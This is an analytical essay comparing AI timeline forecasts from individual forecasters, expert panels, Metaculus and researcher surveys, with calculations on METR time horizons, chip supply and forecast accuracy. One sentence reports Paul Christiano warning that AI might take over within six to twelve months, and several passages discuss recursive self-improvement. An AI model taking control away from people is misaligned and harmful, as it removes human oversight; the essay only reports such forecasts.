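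The dates would still be early without METR's report, since extending Anthropic's own figures on productivity and automation gives late 2027 to mid-2028. METR's estimate changed Kokotajlo's date by perhaps a year, while for Lifland it seems to have replaced a much longer forecast. But the productivity and automation figures also come from Anthropic, so nearly all the methods rely on evidence from one company.

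METR's report has even less bearing on the forecast of a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. As Tadepalli points out, the report concerns the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt that automated researchers would quickly master everything else, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. AI's failures on freelance projects and in simulated offices are better evidence about that step and give some reason to expect it to take longer.

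### Other forecasters who moved

Greenblatt began 2025 thinking that reinforcement learning might produce unusually fast progress that year. By August, he judged that it had not, and he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for full automation by the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress also made a sudden halt less likely.

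He expected time horizons to double every 170 days and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. They were at about one working week in November 2026. At METR's latest doubling time, they would reach two weeks in spring 2027, about nine months ahead of his forecast.

In early 2026, several coding models in a row exceeded his expectations, as did his own trials of agents on large software projects. He nearly doubled his estimate for the end of 2028, to about 26%. His median for AI that is worth more to AI research than all the human researchers was still early 2031, and his median for a Top-Expert-Dominating AI was more than three years later. He thought that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

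Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year over the first half of 2026. In January, he would have been shocked by full automation of AI research in 2027 and thought it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July, he found 2027 imaginable and 2028 plausible. Useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected, revenue had grown faster, and the cost of running models worried him less. Poor performance on messy work was a reason for longer timelines, and he still saw a real chance that automation would take until the mid-2030s.

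Wiblin also quoted Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked for the US government, who wrote in March that events were around the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2019 and 2021. This seems to mean that he had once given only about a 10% chance to progress this fast. He added that "1–4 year timelines are consistent with existing trends". He meant that no measured trend any longer ruled out such early dates, not that they were his median. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano warned in November that AI might take over within six to 12 months. A takeover is a different event from any in the table above.

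### Good updating or overreaction?

The same reversal appears in a wider group. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks forecasts of when AI will do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the forecasting site Metaculus moved their forecasts later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier. FutureSearch had to stretch its definition to include some of these forecasts, so the directions of the revisions are more reliable than the dates.

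The forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they use the same data and influence one another. Kokotajlo revised his forecast in August 2025 after a conversation with Greenblatt. A year later, he lengthened his estimate of the uplift doubling time partly out of respect for Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions.

FutureSearch's author also says that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. If they expect to move a forecast earlier, they should do it now. This gives a rough test for overreaction. If a forecaster starts with a probability *p* that something will happen by a given date, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the answer is known. Someone who overreacts to each new model will usually exceed that total.

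Greenblatt started 2025 at 25%, which allows a total of 0.19. His moves to 15% and then to 26% add up to 0.10² + 0.11² = 0.02, or about 12% of the total, in just under a third of the four years. On this test, his reversal was well within what good updating produces. But two published changes are very few, and they leave out smaller ones; he mentioned having moved noticeably in a single week.

Kokotajlo's record looks more like slow updating. His dates moved later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row, whereas unpredictable changes would reverse direction about half the time. Forecasts normally move somewhat later because each month without the event rules out some early dates, but that effect was too small to explain a change of about three and a half years within one year.

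Mowshowitz likewise thinks that many people who revised in November were making up for not having listened to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting for months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that most forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, had predicted slower progress than occurred.

Forecasters had been too slow before, but their latest revision could still be wrong. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence that year as the default. The revisions of early 2026 followed several models and many months of measurements, while November's rested largely on one partly redacted report about one company. In the November revision, Lifland's forecast moved further in three months than it had in all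 of 2025.

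## How did forecasters with long timelines revise?

Erdil's median for full automation has moved earlier too. In April 2025, he gave it as 2045 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo released on 27 November 2026, gives it as 2040. Of the others in the table, only Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, has publicly changed a date.

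| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier view | Latest view | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Full automation (of remote work in 2025, not defined in 2026) | About 2045 (April 2025) | 2040 (November 2026) | The date, earlier |
| Besiroglu | Full automation of remote work | About 2040 (April 2025) | No newer public median | Unknown |
| Barnett | AI able enough to support growth of 30% a year | 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less (first half of 2025) | No newer public median | Unknown |
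| Patel | Superintelligence | At least "the better part of a decade" away (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) | The date, earlier |
| Andrej Karpathy | AI agents that work | A decade away (October 2025) | No new date, but high praise for coding agents (December 2025) | His opinion of current tools |
| Arvind Narayanan | None with a date | | His framework still holds (July 2026) | Nothing |

### Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett

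Erdil's April 2025 forecast was for the full automation of remote work, but Patel summarized the newer one only as "full automation". If Erdil meant remote work again, his median is now five years earlier. If he meant all paid work, including physical work, the change is larger, because all paid work includes remote work and can't be fully automated before it. Either way, his median for remote work is now 2040 or earlier.

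He also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the first half of 2025, he gave about a 15% chance of AI on a par with the human brain by 2030. The newer outcome sounds at least as demanding and has an earlier deadline, so this part of his forecast seems to have moved as well.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of the same explosion above 50%, which is closer to Erdil's view than their headline dates suggest. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would turn odds of one to four into even odds. According to Patel, they agreed that the difference in probability wasn't huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

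Besiroglu and Barnett do not appear to have published a newer median. FutureSearch includes Erdil and Besiroglu in its chart of forecasts, but gives no figures for them in its text. It says most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025 and mentions Besiroglu as an exception, but this doesn't show what he has thought since. Mechanize's aim of automating all work doesn't indicate when its founders expect to succeed. Barnett's last known date, from the Epoch AI podcast, was for the abilities needed for very fast economic growth, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two founders' dates.

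Their joint essays help to explain why progress in coding need not have changed their dates much. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected AI to write the vast majority of lines of code soon. They pointed out that compilers already write nearly all machine code, and that web developers now need only a few lines for features that once took hundreds. Yet the number of software engineers, they noted, has grown over the past 25 years. They expected engineers to spend more of their time planning features, testing and coordinating with other teams.

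Erdil and his colleagues count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with that expertise. They think this requires AI that can do nearly everything a person does at a computer, so it may happen after AI has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs. This standard is stricter than the one for an Automated Coder, since a company could value its AI more than its programmers and still need both. Their view also qualifies Erdil's 2024 prediction that software engineering would be among the first jobs automated. By 2025, they thought it might be among the first jobs AI started to automate but among the last it automated fully.

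### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel never had a median as late as 2045, but he was a prominent critic of very early dates. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he gave even odds that AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expected it within "the next decade or two". He thought human-level learning on the job would take another five to ten years, and found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build it.

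Patel (2026) abandoned that last point on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then fit so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. His reasons were three months of debates on the question, AI's progress on work that a program can check, and METR's finding that research at Anthropic had sped up.

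Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still maintained that models' poor learning makes them less productive, and that people who think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are wrong. But he now thinks AI can take over AI research first and solve the learning problem afterwards.

A comment under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* had already made that argument. The commenter wrote that if learning on the job was 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, AI that did all the coding and much of the analysis might cut the wait to 1 to 3 years. That would require research to run about five times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is only about a twofold speedup, but even that would shorten Patel's 5 to 10 years to between 2.5 and 5, ending between mid-2028 and the end of 2030 if counted from December 2025. This assumes that research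 on learning speeds up as much as progress on the well-specified tasks METR assessed, which nobody has shown.

Wiblin gives another reason for caution. An AI researcher told him that some PhD work that took a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, largely thanks to shared code. Wiblin loosely calls this a 365-fold gain in productivity, yet the pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant over the decade because the remaining problems were harder. This is one person's anecdote about some tasks, but it shows that researchers can become much more productive without AI progress speeding up.

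Patel's change of mind also adds little independent evidence beyond the revisions by forecasters with short timelines. He relied partly on the same METR report as Lifland and colleagues, who had revised their dates three days earlier. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay.

### Karpathy, Narayanan and Ord

Karpathy, a programmer and co-founder of OpenAI, is often cited as a sceptic who changed his mind. Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and said they would take another decade to get working. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake.

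Wiblin describes Karpathy's change of view as a complete reversal, which is accurate for coding agents. But Karpathy's December remarks were about programming, and he could find coding agents astonishing while still expecting agents for most other work to take until 2035. The remarks therefore don't show that he shortened his ten-year forecast.

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, defended *AI as Normal Technology* in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote lecture at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. This account, which he developed with Sayash Kapoor, holds that AI's effects on society should spread much as those of earlier technologies did. He expects a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He accepted that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and thought the framework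 would remain correct unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. None of this sets a date for full automation, so he had no date to revise.

Wiblin also lists Ord's essay *Broad timelines* among his sources. The title suggests a wide spread of dates, which is different from a late median, and doesn't indicate whether Ord revised his forecast in either direction. Patel's June 2025 forecast also covered a wide range. He gave even odds to fairly late dates, but thought preparing for superintelligence in 2028 made sense.

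### Can AI learn on the job?

Patel's complaint about learning came from trying to use language models in his podcast's production. He had spent more than a hundred hours on this by June 2025, according to his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and still paid a person to do the transcripts. When he rewrote a model's first few paragraphs, it began to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He compared writing better instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one a page of notes.

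Developers can train a model in almost any single skill, but Patel thinks jobs require too many skills to train each one separately. In December he described a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replied that it wouldn't be worth building one training program for the way a particular laboratory prepares its slides and another for the next small task. People are useful because they learn such things from a few words of feedback.

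He also took the AI companies' spending as evidence that they were not close to AI that could learn on the job. They were paying experts to write training tasks on using web browsers and building financial models in Excel, which he argued would be a waste of money if such AI were close.

Erdil and his colleagues were more hopeful about the same training tasks. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) agreed that abilities gained through reinforcement learning carried over poorly to new situations. But they noted that early language models had also needed training for each task, until GPT-3, a much larger model, could pick up new tasks from a few examples. In their essay on software engineering, Erdil and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning was held back more by a lack of data than by a lack of better algorithms, and that with richer practice tasks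 it could produce models that learn from their own successes and failures at work. Mechanize makes such practice tasks, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Patel had invested in Mechanize, so he was arguing against his own commercial interest.

Greenblatt, replying to the June essay, called the gap one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each example, but it was improving at both. He also calculated what a complete solution would mean. A human brain does perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, and he expected companies to train models with 10²⁷ FLOP soon:

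10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

A model that used that computation as efficiently as a person does would be vastly superhuman. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as a person.

Coding agents then improved without visible progress on learning. Wiblin recalls that in autumn 2025 several of Patel's interviews were about what AI needed before it could do significant jobs, such as a hundredfold gain in reliability, continual learning, or a childhood like an animal's. Claude Opus 4.5 appeared that November, and within weeks programmers were giving it whole projects. Wiblin attributes this to more data and computing power, which had made each step less likely to go wrong. Because errors add up over a long task, that can be enough to make handing over the work worthwhile.

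That is good evidence against anyone who claimed that useful agents would require a particular breakthrough. It is weaker evidence against Patel's claim about whole jobs, because the programmers were giving the agents well-specified tasks. His example for 2032 was an AI video editor that, after six months, knows what Patel and his audience like. We can't tell from coding agents whether AI is getting closer to that.

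### Planning when nobody has specified the task

In 2025, Erdil doubted AI's ability to combine skills more than he doubted its memory. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of that year, but this would hardly matter because even travel agents spend little of their time booking flights. He also mentioned an experiment in which Claude played Pokémon Red and got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours, though it could probably have told another player how to get out.

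He and two colleagues at Mechanize later described a similar failure in software. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* (Niederman, Yang and Erdil) discusses a test that gives a model 24 hours to write an emulator, a program that lets a computer run games made for the Game Boy Advance console. Another program can check the result completely, because the same game and button presses always produce the same pictures. The model can even compare its work with a perfect emulator.

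Most models only checked that a game started. More capable ones, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, pressed a button or two to get past the opening menu. None played the games, so their emulators usually started well but broke during play. This suggests a limit to Greenblatt's finding that agents can complete huge projects when the results are easy to check. An agent repairs only the errors that its tests reveal, and choosing good tests requires imagining what people will do. Erdil's example was a user who accidentally pastes a whole document into a password box.

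The AI shop manager that gave almost no thought to strategy showed a similar weakness. But these are failures of current models, and AI has overcome some of the earlier failures Erdil listed. In April 2025, he found it remarkable that models had read so much mathematics without making even a small, interesting connection between two fields. OpenAI's unit distance proof, 13 months later, contained such a connection. Niederman and colleagues also note that simple, exact programming instructions could still challenge models a year earlier but had since become too easy.

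### Will companies be slow to use it?

Narayanan's argument would apply even if AI had none of these weaknesses. New technologies take time to become usable products and then to spread, and he argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Patel rejected this argument even when he expected a slower course himself. In his December essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called blaming slow adoption a "cope", an excuse for AI that wasn't yet good enough. He borrowed an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, that skilled immigrants find their place in an economy quickly. He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's files in minutes, and a company that had tried one copy would know what to expect from the next.

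He thought companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it were as capable as human staff. He estimated that AI revenue was about one ten-thousandth of knowledge workers' wages. The share was already closer to a thousandth, since OpenAI alone was earning roughly $20 billion a year and Erdil puts remote workers' wages at $20 trillion. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of $131 billion a year, about 1/150 of Erdil's figure.

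Programmers' behaviour fits Patel's account better. Tens of thousands of them took up Claude Opus 4.5 within weeks because it had become good enough. But programmers choose many of their own tools and can easily undo a bad change. Hospitals and tax offices have more to lose, so programmers' quick adoption is a poor guide to how fast they would adopt AI. Slow adoption can also delay the use of AI without delaying improvements in its ability.

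### Chips after 2030

Besides weaknesses in current models, forecasters point to a limit on growth that they expect around 2030. Patel wrote in June 2025 that the computing power used to train the largest models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that shortages of chips, electricity and money would end this by about 2030. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and the chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year would drop sharply. Besiroglu's estimate from April 2025, that computing power could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude, gives a similar date. At fourfold growth a year,

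log₄(1,000) ≈ 5.0 years and log₄(10,000) ≈ 6.6 years,

which puts the limit between spring 2030 and the end of 2031.

Wiblin explains that growth in AI computing power should slow once AI companies have taken over nearly all chip factory capacity. They have obtained many of their chips by taking capacity that used to serve phones, computers and games consoles. AI computing power triples each year, while the world's stock of the machines that print advanced chips grows by about 20%.

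A rough calculation shows when the spare capacity might run out. Suppose each machine's output gains about 43% a year in computing power, in line with the past 30% annual fall in the price of computation. AI's share of production must then grow by a factor of

3 / (1.2 × 1.43) ≈ 1.75

every year. On the podcast in April 2025, Patel put that share at about 5% of the most advanced production. It would reach 100% after 5.4 years, in the second half of 2030. From then on, AI computing power could grow only 1.7-fold a year, and a tripling would take two years instead of one. If manufacturers managed to increase the number of machines by 40% a year, the limit would come about two years later.

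A shortage of computing power might limit reinforcement learning most. In December, Patel cited Ord's estimate that a gain equal to one GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. That is six orders of magnitude, well beyond Besiroglu's three or four, though companies can get some of the increase by shifting computing power from other kinds of training. The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index stayed straight until at least June 2026, so it does not yet show the effect of such steep requirements.

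The limit makes late dates more likely only if it arrives before AI has taken over AI research. Patel summed up his June 2025 forecast as "this decade or bust", and Erdil's latest numbers follow a similar pattern. If AI better than any expert would soon lead to full automation, Erdil's numbers imply a 20% chance of full automation in the two years before 2029 and another 30% in the 11 or 12 years after that. That is roughly 10% a year until 2029, then about 4% a year until 2040 if it still hasn't happened. A shortage of chips would produce such a drop, though Erdil may have other reasons for it.

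### What would change their minds?

Besiroglu's two tests from April 2025 are still the clearest. OpenAI's revenue is about a tenth of the $500 billion a year that he named. The other test was finishing an unfamiliar new video game, and Erdil now expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, an online shop for computer games, in 2027. If Erdil is right, AI will soon pass a test that Besiroglu said would substantially change his view. Erdil's own median of 2040 should already allow for this, so he would learn more if AI failed the test than if it passed.

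Erdil also expects AI to control robots in 2027 well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. How it learns these jobs matters for Patel's argument. Patel pointed out in December that people can operate today's robots remotely with very little training, so he blamed robots' clumsiness mainly on how poorly AI learns. Developers were making up for this by collecting practice data in a thousand homes. Folding laundry after that kind of training would be one more pre-built skill, but learning it from a few demonstrations would be evidence that AI was beginning to learn as people do.

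Patel's view in December was hard to refute, because a forecaster who expects every advance to reveal another gap can explain almost any result. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would have made real progress on learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he would then find other abilities missing. He defended moving the goalposts by saying that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Patel changed his mind within a year because of evidence about the speed of AI research, even though revenue was still far below the trillions he had been waiting for.

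Narayanan says recursive self-improvement could make his framework fail, but no one can test this without a threshold for how much self-improvement would count. If the pace of research doubled at one company, that could be the start of such a failure or just a temporary speedup. Because his framework is about AI's effects on society, a clear test would use employment and output, which would change later than AI's abilities.

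Wiblin has named a test that could come sooner. If Andon Labs' AI-run businesses began to profit in competition with human managers, he would take that as a strong sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs.

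## What do panels expect, and who forecast best?

Kokotajlo, Erdil and the others who publish detailed timelines are a small group who read one another's work. Panels include many more people, most of whom haven't staked their reputations on a date. But the date a panel predicts depends heavily on what its organisers asked.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also polls the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. It published its latest results in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from answers collected between 20 April and 11 May.

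The milestone was a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

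Those dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 0.8 puts it back.

| By | Experts' chance, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between those points gives an overall chance of about 31% in 2045 and 50% around 2057. These estimates are approximate because they combine median answers to two questions, but 2057 is a fairer figure than 2050 to compare with Erdil's median.

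The milestone also differs from full automation of remote work. AI could do every remote job adequately without beating the best tenth of professionals. A system could also meet the definition while costing five times as much as a person, and it would then replace hardly anyone.

Panelists were also predicting a vote, which might come well after the event. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* had already objected that, for a question of this kind, it reported predictions of panelists' future opinions as if they were probabilities of the events themselves. The institute then revised the post and the full report.

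The institute has published no earlier answers to this question, so nobody can tell whether the panel's date has moved. It did repeat a summer 2025 question about AI's impact by 2040, which used a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, at 7.25.

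Polling ended about six months before METR published the assessment of Anthropic that changed many individual forecasts. One of the panel's predictions had nearly come true before polling closed. The median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when polling began to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

The experts' next prediction looks even slower. They gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in mid-2030 takes 1.2 doublings, each lasting nearly three years. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would grow from Mythos Preview's level to eight hours by early 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow abruptly, or they did not work out what their answers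 implied.

### Metaculus

About 1,900 people have answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join. To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask deliberately difficult questions using text, images and sound. It must also show skill in robotics and score highly on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems.

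| When | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Late October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

Copies of the Metaculus page kept by Longterm Wiki, a reference site, show that the median was still April 2033 in late February 2026 but was September 2032 by mid-March. The median moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, as most individual forecasts did. The late end of the forecast changed most. In October 2025, the forecast put a 25% chance on a date after June 2045. A year later, it put the same chance on a date after October 2036.

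None of the Metaculus criteria involves holding a job. As Longterm Wiki warns, a system could meet them all and still not work independently well enough to replace workers. But the Metaculus question is harder than the institute's in one respect, because the institute's leaves out physical work. Since the questions differ, the 20-year gap between Metaculus's 2030 and the experts' 2050 does not measure how much the two groups disagree.

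Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, which must solve SAT mathematics problems from a picture and explore every room of an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median forecast was January 2026. By December 2024 it was December 2026, and it is now September 2027. The date slipped even though AI improved enormously over the same period. One possible reason is that somebody must test a single system on every item and announce the result, which AI companies have little reason to do.

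### All tasks or all occupations

The best-known panel date near 2045 comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which gave 2047 for all tasks but 2116 for all occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines could do all tasks "better and more cheaply than human workers", and 774 estimated the same for all occupations.

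For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. Yet the gap exceeded 60 years in all three such surveys, in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field and the one where AI has since advanced fastest.

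Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. A 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, makes the same mistake when it describes the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment. If specialists can misread the question with time to study it, respondents to a long survey probably did too.

A smaller change in wording also moved the date. Half of the respondents chose the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the others chose probabilities for given years. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's implied the same chance by 2057, 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weighted the two methods equally because nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we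 analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that analysts must decide how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

So this survey's date of 2047 provides little support for Erdil's original date of 2045. The survey's milestone includes physical tasks, which Erdil's does not, and its date averages two answers 17 years apart. The superforecasters' 2047 in the LEAP poll is for a third milestone, with a condition attached, so the three dates are close together largely by coincidence.

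### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He included his own from the LEAP panel, which he joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
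| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion; Todd: $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
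| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | None so far |

According to Todd, almost everyone underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public did so the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much, since things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

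He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. If a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

The forecast errors are large but not independent, since the same few models produced most of the surprises. Nearly all the questions concern tests with checkable answers or AI companies' sales. Todd's revenue forecast is probably too high, because the two companies' revenue was still far below it in November.

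### Other scorecards

The institute's own results support Todd on the direction of the errors. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the poll closed, about five years early. (Todd's figure of 53% is higher still. The set of problems changes over time, which may explain the difference.)

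The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts that 169 experts and superforecasters made in a 2022 tournament. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
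| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four results gives about 65. The outcomes would favour the experts by 65 to one if they were independent, but they were not, because better language models caused all four. Treating them as a single surprise of average size gives a ratio nearer three to one.

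Over all 38 settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. In climate technology, experts again expected faster change than superforecasters did, but here they were less accurate. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts may therefore have done better on AI because they generally expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. Neither group's typical member did better than a simple program that extended current trends.

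Todd's "almost everyone" is also a little too broad. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. At the start of 2025, their median forecast for the year-end FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated progress in cybersecurity and computer use, and badly underestimated revenue, predicting $16 billion for three AI companies that reached $30.4 billion.

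### From test scores to whole jobs

Epoch AI found that people in that survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 were not significantly better or worse at predicting 2025 than those who expected it later. This suggests that accuracy on benchmarks is a poor guide to the date of full automation. Epoch AI also points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree largely over what benchmark scores show about progress towards human-level AI. Two people can therefore predict every score correctly and still disagree by decades about when jobs will be automated.

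In the oldest of the surveys, from 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would manage 32 separate tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked those predictions in 2023 and judged them about right overall. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported that the same researchers gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2061, and of full automation of labour only by 2138. They had no consistent view of when machines would do everything, and if the two dates are for the same event, at least one is wrong by decades.

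It is also unclear how to correct a long forecast for short-range errors. Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030 at the earliest, and it came close more than three years early. Taking three years off the LEAP experts' 2050 gives 2047. But AI also needed only about a quarter of the time Todd had allowed, and cutting the experts' 24 years to a quarter gives 2032. The first correction assumes that the error is a fixed number of years, and the second assumes that it grows with the length of the forecast. A mathematics test cannot show whether either assumption holds for office work.

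The question about GDP and employment is the one in Todd's list that comes closest to the automation of whole jobs, and the cautious majority was right about it. This is weak evidence for full automation in the 2040s, because people who expect it around 2030 did not generally expect large effects by now either.

Ordinary people are also more likely to expect impressive achievements from AI than to expect it to do their own jobs. In surveys reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39% of US adults thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers thought it would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half. Both groups could be right about their own jobs. Workers know the parts of their jobs that no benchmark includes, while Anthropic's staff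 know more about the models and do work that the models are unusually well suited to.

In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks such as human extinction. Those risks are a different subject from automation, but this comparison is the closest thing anyone has to a direct test of whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this skill extends to less traditional ones.

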